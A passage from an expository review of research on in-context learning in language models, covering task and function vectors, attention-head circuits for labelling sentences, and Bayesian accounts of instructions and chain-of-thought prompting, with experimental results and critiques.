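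For the first vector after the label, only the label shows which sequence to resume. From the second vector on, the network can also identify the sequence from the previous vector. It learned to continue a resumed sequence much earlier in training than it learned to restart one from its label, and it used separate circuits for the two. Daniels and colleagues then tested training checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model, on translation from demonstrations. OLMo could also continue a translation before it could reliably produce the first token of one.

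## The circuit that labels sentences in pretrained language models

In small networks trained on Markov chains, a single task vector can transfer one chain's probabilities to a run on another chain. In 2023, two research groups found similar vectors in pretrained language models.

### Task vectors and function vectors

A model given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" answers "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether the model first condenses the demonstrations into a description of the task and then applies it to the query. Their test takes two runs:

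1. The first prompt contains the demonstrations and a dummy query, such as "Plum →". The researchers record the residual stream at the final arrow after one of the middle layers. This is the task vector.
2. The second prompt is only "Corn →". The researchers overwrite the residual stream at the arrow, after the same layer, with the task vector, and the remaining layers finish the computation.

The second run has no demonstrations, so it can get the task only from the vector. The dummy query ensures that the vector does not already contain the answer for "Corn".

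The experiments covered 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The vector preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy that demonstrations gave. With neither demonstrations nor a vector, the models reached only 10–20%. On average, these vectors meet the standard in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), which counts a task vector as successfully formed if its accuracy is close to that of ordinary in-context learning and higher than the model's accuracy without demonstrations.

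Hendel and colleagues also gave the model demonstrations of one task and the vector of another. When the demonstrations showed the past tense and the vector was for "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. So the later layers rely mainly on the vector even when they could attend to the demonstrations.

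Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that put the task there. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for a task $t$, and call this average $\bar a^t$. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled labels, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rose:

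$$\text{effect of head } a = p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ a := \bar a^t) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt}).$$

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* selects the 10 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads with the largest average effect across tasks. The sum of these heads' average outputs on a task is the *function vector* for that task. The paper adds this vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the network.

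| Model | Shuffled labels | With function vector | No demonstrations | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39% | 91% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 33% | 91% | 7% | 57% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52% | 97% | 8% | 84% |

These are averages over six tasks and include only queries that the model answers correctly after ten demonstrations. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "The word 'x' means" with an antonym of x 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55% of the time with it. Adding a function vector in the late layers had little effect, so Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers computations in later layers instead of contributing the answer directly.

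A network may contain a more abstract representation of a task than the function vector. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) looked for heads that represent a concept the same way in open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Almost none of the top 20 such heads were also among the top 20 function-vector heads.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Induction heads were the older candidate for the mechanism of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score, using repeated sequences of random tokens, and a function-vector score, using Todd and colleagues' method. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores are correlated,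 and the top heads on one score typically rank above about 90–95% of all heads on the other.

They then replaced the outputs of the top 1–20% of heads of each kind with averages, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy somewhat, but removing function-vector heads reduced it more, especially in larger models. To check whether heads with both functions caused these drops, they repeated the test without removing any heads in the top 2% of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it considerably.

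This seems to contradict Crosbie and Shutova (2024), who found that removing a few induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B reduced performance on abstract patterns by up to about 32%, to nearly chance. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results to heads that have both functions, but neither model was among the twelve they studied. The earlier argument for induction heads also relied on a different measure, the fall in loss over a long text. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads matter more for that measure in models above 345 million parameters.

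The comparison favours function-vector heads to some extent, because the method selects them for their effect on answers to few-shot prompts. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduces this bias but does not remove it. The order in which the heads develop during training also complicates the conclusion. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads could explain it. Many of the later function-vector heads had started as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the function-vector mechanism to develop.

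### A task vector as a single demonstration

Neither of the 2023 papers explains how a network forms a task vector or what the later layers do with it. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conjecture in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that an inserted task vector acts as a single demonstration, formed as a weighted sum of the original ones.

They start from linear attention. If the demonstrations pair input vectors $x_i$ with output vectors $y_i$, one gradient step from zero applies a matrix proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i^{\top}$ to the query. A task vector with weights $\beta_i$ would replace all the demonstrations by one, and the matrix would become

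$$W = \Big(\sum_i \beta_i y_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i \beta_i x_i\Big)^{\top}.$$

This matrix has rank one, so all its outputs lie on a single line. The theory therefore predicts that a task vector should fail at some tasks that demonstrations can convey. One such task is to switch the case of a letter, with demonstrations such as a → A and B → b. Represent lower case by $(1,0)$ and upper case by $(0,1)$. With both demonstrations, the first matrix is

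$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which turns each case into the other. Averaging the demonstrations first gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ for both input and output. The resulting matrix has ¼ in every entry, so it maps either case to an even mixture of the two.

No choice of weights avoids the problem. If a rank-one matrix maps $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$, both are outputs of the matrix and so lie on the same line, which means $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$ and must return $x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1, and the matrix can only copy or negate $x$.

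Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama-7B by combining ordinary tasks with their inverses:

| Task | One direction: demonstrations | One direction: task vector | Both directions mixed: demonstrations | Both directions mixed: task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| "go" to "going" | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular to plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |
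| English to French | 83% | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| Copy a letter | – | – | 100% | 98% |
| Antonyms | – | – | 83% | 73% |

The predicted failures occurred, and so did the exceptions, if antonyms count as negation. The letter task is the clearest example, because demonstrations gave perfect accuracy while the vector usually produced the right letter in a random case. The translation result is weaker evidence, since the model did poorly on the mixed task even with demonstrations. A simpler possible explanation is that, by the middle layers, the model has computed which direction its current query requires. A vector taken from a prompt with a lower-case query would then encode "to upper case" and be wrong for half of the new queries.

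If one vector holds too little information, using several should improve accuracy. Dong and colleagues inserted a different vector at every arrow of a prompt with a few demonstrations. With four demonstrations in Llama-13B, accuracy on the mixed tasks was 72.5%, slightly higher than the 70.4% they got with a single vector at the last arrow.

In a rival theory, the task vector is an offset in the space of word meanings, so that "Poland" plus a vector for "capital of" gives "Warsaw". Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* that a simplified transformer with softmax attention can learn to work this way from question-and-answer sentences. They limit the claim to recalling facts with one-token answers. An offset cannot explain antonyms, because if adding $v$ to "hot" gives "cold", adding $v$ to "cold" gives "hot" plus $2v$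 instead of "hot".

More recent evidence suggests that models represent the task in a small subspace of the residual stream with more than one dimension. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, corrupted the demonstrations in prompts about factual relations, then restored part of the activations from an intact prompt. In Llama-3-8B, restoring 68–73 of the 4,096 dimensions recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while restoring all the other dimensions recovered none.

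### Twin prompts

Gao and Gao (November 2026) trace a complete path from demonstrations to answer in three models that label sentences with one of two arbitrary labels. The models are Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, all *base models*, which have had no instruction tuning. The prompts resemble the earlier example, in which "bar" follows complaints about a train and a damp room, and "foo" follows praise for a guide and a cheerful journey home. The labels there alternate, starting with "bar", and the query is "I would happily stay there again".

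Most of the experiments use *twin prompts*, which are identical token for token except in one place. Researchers can then copy an activation from one twin into the same position in the other. If this moves the second twin's answer part of the way toward the first's, the activation carries the information that differs between the prompts.

| Difference between the twins | What it isolates |
|---|---|
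| The two labels trade places throughout | The identity of each label |
| One demonstration has a sentence of the other class | The class of the sentence before a label |
| One demonstration has another sentence of the same class | Nothing relevant (a control) |
| The query belongs to the other class | The class of the query |
| Each repeated label becomes a new one | Whether any label has occurred twice |

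The measure is the *margin*, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. Gao and Gao compared the heads they picked with random heads from the same layers, and confirmed their choices on new prompts.

### Keys and values at the label tokens

By the time the model reaches the query, the residual stream at the first "bar" encodes both the label "bar" and the class of the sentence before it, which was a complaint. Gao and Gao call each label token a *slot* in a memory, with the sentence's class as the key and the label's identity as the value.

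Swapping the labels in Qwen lowers the margin by 7.18 nats. A complete transplant must reproduce this drop, so only partial transplants are informative. Transplanting only the values in layers 21–29 reproduces 86% of the drop. In the eight heads that distinguish the classes most sharply, transplanting the values lowers the margin by 2.16 nats, while transplanting the keys raises it by 0.56 nats.

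Changing a sentence has the opposite pattern. Replacing it with one from a different class, such as swapping the complaint about the train for a cheerful sentence while keeping the label "bar", lowers the margin by 2.87 nats on prompts with six demonstrations. In the same eight heads, the keys at the label tokens account for 0.55 nats of this drop, while the values raise the margin by 0.10 nats. A different sentence of the same class changes the margin by only 0.08 nats, so these heads use the class rather than the wording.

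About twenty heads in layers 10–23 write the key. At a label token, each of these heads attends to the preceding sentence and adds a vector for its class to the residual stream. No single head accounts for more than 5% of the effect.

The key can only describe a class that the model already represents. When the labels depended on the parity of a word's letters or on rules about digits, the models never learned them, however many demonstrations they had, and Gao and Gao could not read these classes linearly from the activations. Writing the missing key into the slots by hand, along with a matching signal at the query, raised accuracy on such prompts from 50% to 71%. This makes the old dispute over whether models recognise or learn tasks less sharp, because the model learns to pair "foo" with praise from the prompt but must already have praise as a category.

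### Matching the query to the slots

The model must assign a class to the query about staying again before the query can match a key. In Qwen, two heads in layers 22 and 23 do much of this. Replacing the query with one of the other class shifts the margin by 1.33 nats, and these two heads account for 40% of the shift. They write the class in a different direction from the one in the keys, so the readers' weights have to map one direction to the other. The other two models use more heads for this step.

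About ninety heads in the upper layers, the *readers*, attend from the final arrow to the slots whose keys match and copy their values. In the example, they attend more to the two "foo" tokens. They resemble induction heads that match on a sentence's class instead of an exact token. A test with random repeated tokens can miss such heads, which may be one reason induction heads seemed unimportant in Yin and Steinhardt's larger models.

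To measure how much of the computation goes through the readers, Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of twenty of them with their outputs on a twin with a sentence of the other class. With made-up words as labels, this reproduced 1.08 nats of the 1.80-nat difference between the twins, or 60%. Twenty readers accounted for the whole difference in SmolLM3 and about half of it in Llama.

Only part of what the readers collect goes straight to the output. In Qwen, about a quarter to a third first goes through attention heads in the last six layers, and about 40% through the late MLPs.

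### A formula for the readers' attention

Because attention weights always sum to 1, the readers put their unused attention on the first position of the prompt, which is called the *attention sink*. Let $N$ be the number of slots and $n_m$ the number that match the query. Let $L$ be the attention score of a matching slot and $L_{\text{sink}}$ that of the sink, measured so that non-matching slots score 0. All other positions together contribute $n_{\text{rest}}$ to the softmax total $Z$. The matching slots then receive a share $m$ of the head's attention:

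$$m = \frac{n_m e^{L}}{Z}, \qquad Z = n_m e^{L} + (N - n_m) + e^{L_{\text{sink}}} + n_{\text{rest}}.$$

When $L = 3.5$, $L_{\text{sink}} = 4$, $n_{\text{rest}} = 20$ and six of twelve slots match, the matching slots contribute 6 × 33.1 = 198.7, the other slots 6, the remaining positions 20 and the sink 54.6. So $m$ = 198.7/279.3 = 0.71. If the twelve demonstrations cover six classes, only two slots match, and $m$ falls to 0.44. Gao and Gao measured 0.6–0.8 in the first case and about 0.45 in the second for the sharpest readers.

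The formula follows from the definition of softmax, but the claim that a head's constants stay the same from prompt to prompt is empirical. Only $L$ and the sum $n_{\text{rest}} + e^{L_{\text{sink}}}$ can be estimated, because the two terms of the sum never appear separately. With constants fitted to prompts with twelve demonstrations, the formula matched the measured attention to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. This is a weak test for many of these heads, which put only a few hundredths of their attention on matching slots, so the formula was unlikely to be off by more than that margin.

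The constants transferred to prompts with one demonstration per class, with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama. They failed on prompts with eighteen demonstrations, where the errors were 0.15 and 0.13 and the formula predicted too much attention for more than 90% of heads.

The formula mispredicts attention to the sink. In the example, the sink's share falls from 0.36 to 0.20 when the number of matching slots rises from two to six. But Qwen's sharpest reader heads kept 0.34–0.36 of their attention on the sink regardless of the number of slots or the length of the prompt. Their total attention to matching slots was also nearly constant, so extra slots only divided it further. Gao and Gao cannot yet explain why. The formula is still a fair summary for prompts of one length, but fixed scores evidently do not control these heads.

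### The repeat signal and the brakes

With one demonstration per label, the models rarely give the right label, although the slots contain all the necessary information. Gao and Gao trace this failure to a gate. Sixteen heads in Qwen's early layers detect when a label has occurred before, and later heads combine this information into one direction at the final arrow. The gate opens in the example because both labels repeat.

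The gate works mainly by lowering the readers' score for the sink. Adding the gate's direction to prompts without repeated labels lowered this score, relative to matching slots, by 3.65 nats in one reader. With the constants above and four slots, one of which matches, a drop of this size would raise attention to the matching slot from 0.015 to 0.30.

This account is incomplete. Removing the sixteen detectors from Qwen moves the signal only about halfway to its level on prompts without repeats, and the source of the other half is unknown. Only a quarter to a third of the gate's effect on the answer goes through the twenty readers' query vectors. The gate is much weaker in Llama, which still outputs a label on 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% in Qwen. Removing the detectors changes the signal in all three models but makes the answers worse in the expected way only in Qwen.

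The readers attend more to recent slots, which would favour "foo" here because it came last. Another 24 heads, which Gao and Gao call *brakes*, reduce the model's preference for the most recent label. Removing them from Qwen raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, compared with 0.22 for random heads. But the model then tended to choose whichever label came last.

### Why the circuit needs so many heads

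No head in Qwen directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. In practice, 14 heads write half of the change when the class flips, and 46 write 80% of it. Gao and Gao conclude that the model has to use many heads because each one's output is limited.

Their own test suggests that this is only part of the reason. When the labels were made-up words, removing seventeen of the twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats. Quadrupling the output of the other three still left the margin 0.46 nats below normal, and amplifying them more made the shortfall worse, so the seventeen must contribute something that the three lack. The arithmetic also does not explain why training made each head's output weak.

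A further test replaced the outputs of all unlisted heads at the final position. In Qwen, the first complete list of 79 heads kept about 60% of the margin. A search using meaningful labels then added 110 heads. With the longer list, the margin was more than twice the intact model's, while keeping random sets of the same size destroyed it. The listed heads, which are 16% of all heads, are therefore sufficient for reading the slots, but they do not reproduce the model's behaviour exactly. The full model still builds the slots earlier in the computation.

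Gao and Gao found no step that resembles fitting a rule or gradient descent, and they describe in-context learning in this setting as retrieval. Their account is still close to the gradient-descent one, because the readers add up labels, weighted by how well each demonstration matches the query, and Dragutinović and colleagues obtain the same kind of sum from one gradient step with softmax attention. Gao and Gao's evidence does count against a process that corrects the remaining errors on the demonstrations over many steps.

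### Word labels, model size and instruction tuning

When the labels are meaningful words such as "animal" and "food", the model can use their meanings as well as the demonstrations. To separate the two influences, Gao and Gao also ran each prompt with the words exchanged. If $M_{\text{nat}}$ and $M_{\text{ex}}$ are the two margins, then

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{nat}} + M_{\text{ex}}}{2}, \qquad P = \frac{M_{\text{nat}} - M_{\text{ex}}}{2}$$

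are the parts that follow the demonstrations and the meanings. In Qwen3-4B the margins were 5.40 and 0.35 nats, so $R$ is 2.87 and $P$ is 2.52. The circuit carries $R$, though with many more active readers than for arbitrary labels. The preference for a word's usual meaning comes largely from outside the circuit, and some of the brakes hold it down.

They repeated the search in four sizes of Qwen3:

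| Parameters | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R$, from demonstrations (nats) | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| $P$, from word meanings (nats) | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Number of readers | 70 | 48 | 89 | 103 |
| Sum of the readers' effects (nats) | 2.08 | 2.60 | 4.69 | 5.94 |
| Sum of the brakes' effects on $P$ (nats) | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.61 | 4.03 |

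The same kinds of heads and a gate appear at every model size. Larger models follow exchanged labels better because $R$ grows faster than $P$. Gao and Gao single out the brakes on word meaning as the quantity that rises with this ability. But the readers' total effect also rises with each increase in size, so the results from four models don't establish which of the two is responsible. The sums for the larger models also include more than twice as many tested heads.

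The 189 heads found in the 4-billion-parameter base model keep 79% of $R$ on their own in its instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning multiplied both $R$ and $P$ by about 2.5, to 7.30 and 6.75 nats, and left their ratio almost unchanged. In this model, at least, it strengthened the existing circuit rather than replacing it.

Two other experiments concern how the circuit's parts form during training. Both the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the open model OLMo-2 copied repeated labels from the earliest checkpoint tested. The smaller version learned only later to hold back when no label repeats, and it never learned to match by class. The larger one already held back at its first checkpoint and later learned to match by class. In the small transformer that Gao and Gao trained from scratch, one or two readers were enough. They could also manipulate the gate that the model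 developed when trained on one kind of data. In one run, pushing the signal towards "no repeats" cut the margin from 9.1 to 0.7 nats, while a random push of the same size left it at 7.0. They could not both open and close the gate fully in any run.

### Limits and failed predictions

The detailed account covers two-class labelling of short sentences, with at most twelve demonstrations and mostly one-token labels. Gao and Gao did not study instructions, long-form tasks or prompts that require distinguishing many classes. The largest model they examined has 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading models of late 2026.

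They wrote down many predictions in advance, and several failed in addition to the formula's prediction for longer prompts. They expected training on prompts with many demonstrations to strengthen the brakes, because favouring recent labels lowers accuracy on such prompts. After 400 steps, the brakes were no stronger than after training on short prompts, while the readers had become about three times as important in both cases. They expected removing the seven heads that contribute most directly to the answer to lower the margin by 0.3–0.5 nats, but it fell by 0.16, with an interval that included zero. They also expected at most ten further heads in Qwen's last eight layers to matter for word labels, but found 37.

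## Instructions and worked steps in models of task inference

Most people who prompt a language model tell it in words what they want, and many give no demonstrations. Gao and Gao's circuit does not cover such prompts, and most Bayesian theories omit the instruction or treat it as part of a fixed format. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong and colleagues add the instruction to the latent-task model as another piece of evidence.

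They assume that, in pretraining text, a task $t$ comes with the instruction $i$ with some probability $p(i\mid t)$. "Translate into French" precedes a French sentence far more often than it precedes a sum, so it is evidence for translation. Taking logarithms turns the posterior odds of the right task $t^*$ against a wrong task $t$ into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{p(t^*\mid z)}{p(t\mid z)} = \ln\frac{\pi(t^*)}{\pi(t)} + \ln\frac{p(i\mid t^*)}{p(i\mid t)} + \sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln\frac{p(d_n\mid t^*)}{p(d_n\mid t)}.$$

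Here $z$ is the prompt, $\pi$ the prior, $N$ the number of demonstrations and $d_n$ the $n$-th of them. (The full formula has another fixed term, for the query.)

Suppose a prompt contains the instruction "subtract", but its demonstrations show addition. Both tasks are equally common, the instruction favours subtraction by 3 nats, and each demonstration favours addition by 0.5 nats. After $N$ demonstrations, the log-odds of addition are $-3+0.5N$. The two tasks are therefore equally likely after six demonstrations, and addition is more likely from the seventh on. Likewise, an instruction that favours the right task by 3 nats provides as much evidence as six demonstrations.

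Without demonstrations, the model has to infer the task from the instruction and the prior alone. Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, bound the error in this case by the pretraining error plus the *ambiguity* of the prompt, which is one minus the posterior probability of the most likely task. "Albert Einstein was" is ambiguous because "German", "a physicist" and "wise" each fit a different task, and asking for his profession would remove most of the ambiguity.

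However, this bound measures error against the most likely task, which may not be the one the user meant. In the example above, "subtract" with no demonstrations leaves an ambiguity of only 5%, and the model would be confidently wrong. The proof also assumes a transformer large enough to memorise every possible text. For texts of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50, the transformer's width would be of the order of $50^{11}$, or about $5\times10^{18}$.

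### Seven prompt formats

Tong and colleagues call an instruction *supported* for a task if pretraining ever paired the two, and *unsupported* otherwise. An instruction can be unsupported even if it uses common words correctly. For example, "please revert with the numbers" means "please reply with the numbers" in Indian English. If "revert" occurs in the training data mainly in code, where it means "undo", the data may never pair this instruction with drafting a reply.

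| Placement | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Stated once | "Classify ticket priority" | "Revert", meaning reply |
| Copied into every demonstration | "task: sentiment" in each record | "operation: Atlas", a company's private name for routing tickets |
| Different in every demonstration | "sentiment", "tone" | "triage_acme", "route_7G" |

The seventh format is a supported instruction with typos in some of the demonstrations, such as "sentimnet".

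For the three supported formats, the error bound given earlier for familiar tasks, $\beta e^{-\alpha N}+\varepsilon_M$, holds once $N$ is large enough. The rate $\alpha$ is the average evidence per demonstration against the closest rival task, halved to allow for unlucky demonstrations. The factor $\beta$ covers everything that does not grow with $N$, including the instruction. With one rival task and the numbers above, $\alpha$ is 0.25 and $\beta$ is $e^3$, about 20. The first term falls below 1 only after twelve demonstrations, although on average the total evidence favors the correct task after six. The model error $\varepsilon_M$ is the largest gap between the trained model and the exact Bayesian answer on any supported prompt.

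Only demonstrations on which the tasks disagree contribute to $\alpha$. The pairs Japan → Tokyo and France → Paris fit both "capital" and "largest city", so they don't determine whether the answer for the USA is Washington or New York. Australia → Sydney and Turkey → Istanbul fit only "largest city", so the answer is New York.

Copying an instruction adds no evidence. Somebody chose the wording once and a template repeated it, so the theory treats all the copies as one observation. If every copy counted separately, the misleading "subtract" would count 3 nats against the right task per demonstration, and the 0.5 nats of evidence from each demonstration could never outweigh it. Paraphrases that different people chose independently do count separately, and each one adds to the evidence for the right task if it is supported.

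A different unsupported instruction in each demonstration can add a new cost every time. This table gives the posterior probability of the right task when demonstrations are worth 0.5 nats each:

| Demonstrations | One misleading instruction costing 3 nats | A new one in each demonstration, costing 0.3 nats | A new one in each demonstration, costing 0.7 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% | 50% |
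| 3 | 18% | 65% | 35% |
| 6 | 50% | 77% | 23% |
| 12 | 95% | 92% | 8% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 98% | 2% |

In the last column, adding demonstrations makes the wrong task more likely. Tong and colleagues prove that this can happen with two tasks whenever the average cost of the instructions exceeds the average evidence. Their earlier paper, *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026), makes a weaker argument. It derives an upper limit on the error that does not shrink to zero and describes this as a failure to converge, but the error itself could still shrink to zero.

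Typos fall between these cases. If one demonstration in ten has a typo that reduces the gain by 2 nats, the average gain drops from 0.5 to 0.3 nats per demonstration, which only slows learning. If one in four has such a typo, the average gain is zero.

### Instructions with zero probability

For an unsupported instruction, $p(i\mid t^*)$ is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. If pretraining paired the instruction with another task that could also have produced the demonstrations, Bayes' rule gives the right task a posterior of zero, however many demonstrations follow. If pretraining paired the instruction with no task, the prompt has zero probability and the posterior is undefined.

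Tong and colleagues avoid this by assuming a finite value. They represent instructions by their token embeddings and draw a straight line from a supported instruction to the unsupported one. They then extend the instruction's log-odds from the supported end to the other, because a transformer's scores change smoothly along this line. This gives a single fixed penalty, which the growing evidence from demonstrations eventually exceeds.

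Any finite number would give the same conclusion, as they acknowledge, so the conclusion rests mostly on the assumption. The pretraining data don't determine the number either. In their counterexample, they add a polynomial to one of a model's output scores. The polynomial is zero at every supported instruction and arbitrarily large at the unsupported one, so the altered model has the same pretraining loss but can respond completely differently to the unsupported instruction.

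The assumption matters less if "never paired" means "very rarely paired". An instruction that is a million times more common with the wrong task than with the right one favors the wrong task by 13.8 nats, which 28 demonstrations of 0.5 nats each outweigh. The theorem for supported instructions covers this case. The doubtful part is then $\varepsilon_M$, because a model may have learned little about pairings that were very rare in training.

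An experiment with small transformers suggests that this error can be large. Tong and colleagues trained five networks on three modular-arithmetic tasks for which they could calculate the reference probabilities. They moved an instruction's embedding away from a supported one and measured the distance in units of the typical separation between supported instructions. At a distance of 0.25, the largest gap between the network's probabilities and the reference averaged 0.13 with one demonstration and 0.10 with 64. At a distance of 2, it averaged 0.41 with one demonstration and 0.54 with 64. With a gap of 0.54, a network could assign a probability of only 0.46 to an answer whose reference probability is 1.

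They also followed such a line in the language model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, from "Perform addition modulo 17" to "Perform subtraction modulo 17". The log-probability of the correct answer changed more than five times as fast in the middle of the line as near the addition instruction. Behaviour near a familiar instruction is therefore a poor predictor of behaviour further away.

### Misleading instructions in a language model

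The main test on a large language model used Qwen3-235B-A22B and three-digit addition. Every demonstration gave the correct sum as its answer, but the symbol between the numbers depended on the condition. It was always + in one condition, always × in another, and in a third it was ×, / or −, chosen separately for each demonstration. Tong and colleagues gave the model 1 to 50 demonstrations and recorded how much each additional one changed the log-probabilities of the correct digits.

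With + these hardly changed. With × they were unstable at first and then settled as the demonstrations accumulated. With the mixed symbols, large jumps continued even at high numbers of demonstrations. This matches the predicted difference between one fixed cost and a cost that keeps recurring. But all the prompts had the same query and the same answer, 1345, and the measure is the stability of the prediction, not its accuracy. There is also a simpler explanation: a model can learn from the prompt that × means plus here, whereas the mixed symbols have no such consistent meaning. (Nobody knows how often Qwen's training data pair × with sums, so the experiment cannot test the case of zero probability.)

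Another experiment tested the claim that copies of an instruction count only once. Small transformers saw up to 64 instructions, some of them copies, alongside demonstrations that fitted all the tasks equally well. In networks trained on a mixture of copied and independent instructions, the answer depended on the number of distinct instructions but not on the total number. The effect was in the predicted direction but much too small. Under the probabilities chosen for the experiment, replacing one distinct instruction for addition with one for subtraction should shift the log-odds by 2.6 nats, but the fitted shift was 0.0003 nats. The networks had evidently learned very little of the Bayesian calculation, so the result only weakly supports the theory.

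The evidence that informative demonstrations help is stronger. Tong and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models to name the sport linked to a country, after eight demonstrations that either pointed to one rule or were compatible with several:

| Model | Ambiguous demonstrations | Identifying demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16% | 56% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 20% | 60% |

On a similar task, naming a person linked to a company, the identifying demonstrations again worked better. However, the larger model's accuracy with them fell from 94% with two demonstrations to 85% with eight. The theory predicts that adding informative demonstrations only helps. Each set contained ten pairs, so a few unfortunate examples might explain the drop.

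In small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, the error also fell with each doubling of the number of demonstrations, but much more slowly than it would under exact Bayesian inference. When every demonstration distinguished the three tasks, the exact posterior put 4% of the probability on the wrong tasks after one demonstration and almost none after eight, while the networks put 50% and 6% on them.

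### Chain-of-thought as a series of familiar tasks

Even a perfectly clear instruction cannot make a model select a task that is missing from the pretraining mixture. *Chain-of-thought* prompting asks the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, or shows such steps in the demonstrations. Jiao and colleagues repeat a well-known example, in which a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After a demonstration that gave only a final answer, a model answered 27. A model is much more likely to reach the correct answer, 9, when the demonstration includes the intermediate steps.

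Their explanation is that the problem as a whole may be unfamiliar, but each step (subtracting, adding, stating the result) is a task from pretraining. The two papers by Tong, Zeng and Zhang give the same explanation. The demonstrations show which familiar task comes at each step, and the model has to identify only one task at a time.

For a chain of $K$ steps, Tong and colleagues add up the errors of the steps:

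$$\text{final error} \;\le\; \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\Big(\beta_k e^{-\alpha_k N}+\varepsilon_k\Big).$$

This holds because the answer is right if every step is right, and the chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the individual chances. Five steps that each fail 2% of the time give a final error of at most 10%. With fifty such steps the bound reaches 100% and is uninformative, although the chance of at least one failure would be about 64% if the failures were independent. A single step that fails 30% of the time adds as much to the bound as fifteen steps that each fail 2% of the time.

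The simple form of the bound applies to a program that calls the model separately for each step and supplies only the matching step of every demonstration. In ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes one continuous text with all the preceding text in context. The paper adds a term to the bound for any harm caused by the additional context, but gives no reason why the term should be small.

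To test the idea, Tong and colleagues trained small networks on three operations modulo 17: $x+1$, $2x$ and $x-3$. Applied in that order, they give $2x-1$, which was not in the training data. The comparison plan also reaches $2x-1$ in three steps, but the first two, $x+2$ and $2x-2$, were not in the training data either.

| Demonstrations | Error without steps | Error with familiar steps | Error with unfamiliar steps |
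|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4% | 45.6% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 7.2% | 87.7% |
| 16 | 96.3% | 1.6% | 90.4% |
| 64 | 96.5% | 0.8% | 89.8% |

Writing out steps is not enough, because the network must also be able to do each step. (Guessing among 17 numbers would be wrong 94% of the time.) But the experiments on task diversity suggest that training on only three operations does little to make a network learn anything more general. A language model that can add any two numbers could easily compute $x+2$, so the steps "familiar" to it must include many more than the exact tasks in its training data. In all 840 measurements, the final error was no larger than the sum of the step errors, as the rules of probability guarantee.

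A similar experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B on 20,000 six-digit sums and then tested it on seven-digit addition with two different plans. The first plan, which splits off the last digits, improved accuracy considerably. For 1,234,561 + 1,323,212, the model adds 123,456 and 132,321, multiplies the result by 10, and then adds 1 + 2. The second plan splits off the millions, which requires adding seven-digit numbers along the way, and it did worse than answering directly.

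The comparison is unfair, though, because the model received extra training on the steps of the better plan (10,000 examples of each operation) and none on the steps of the worse one. The earlier paper by Tong and colleagues reports the same comparison, with extra training on 500,000 examples of the better plan. The results show that practised steps help, but they are weaker evidence about how to divide up a problem.

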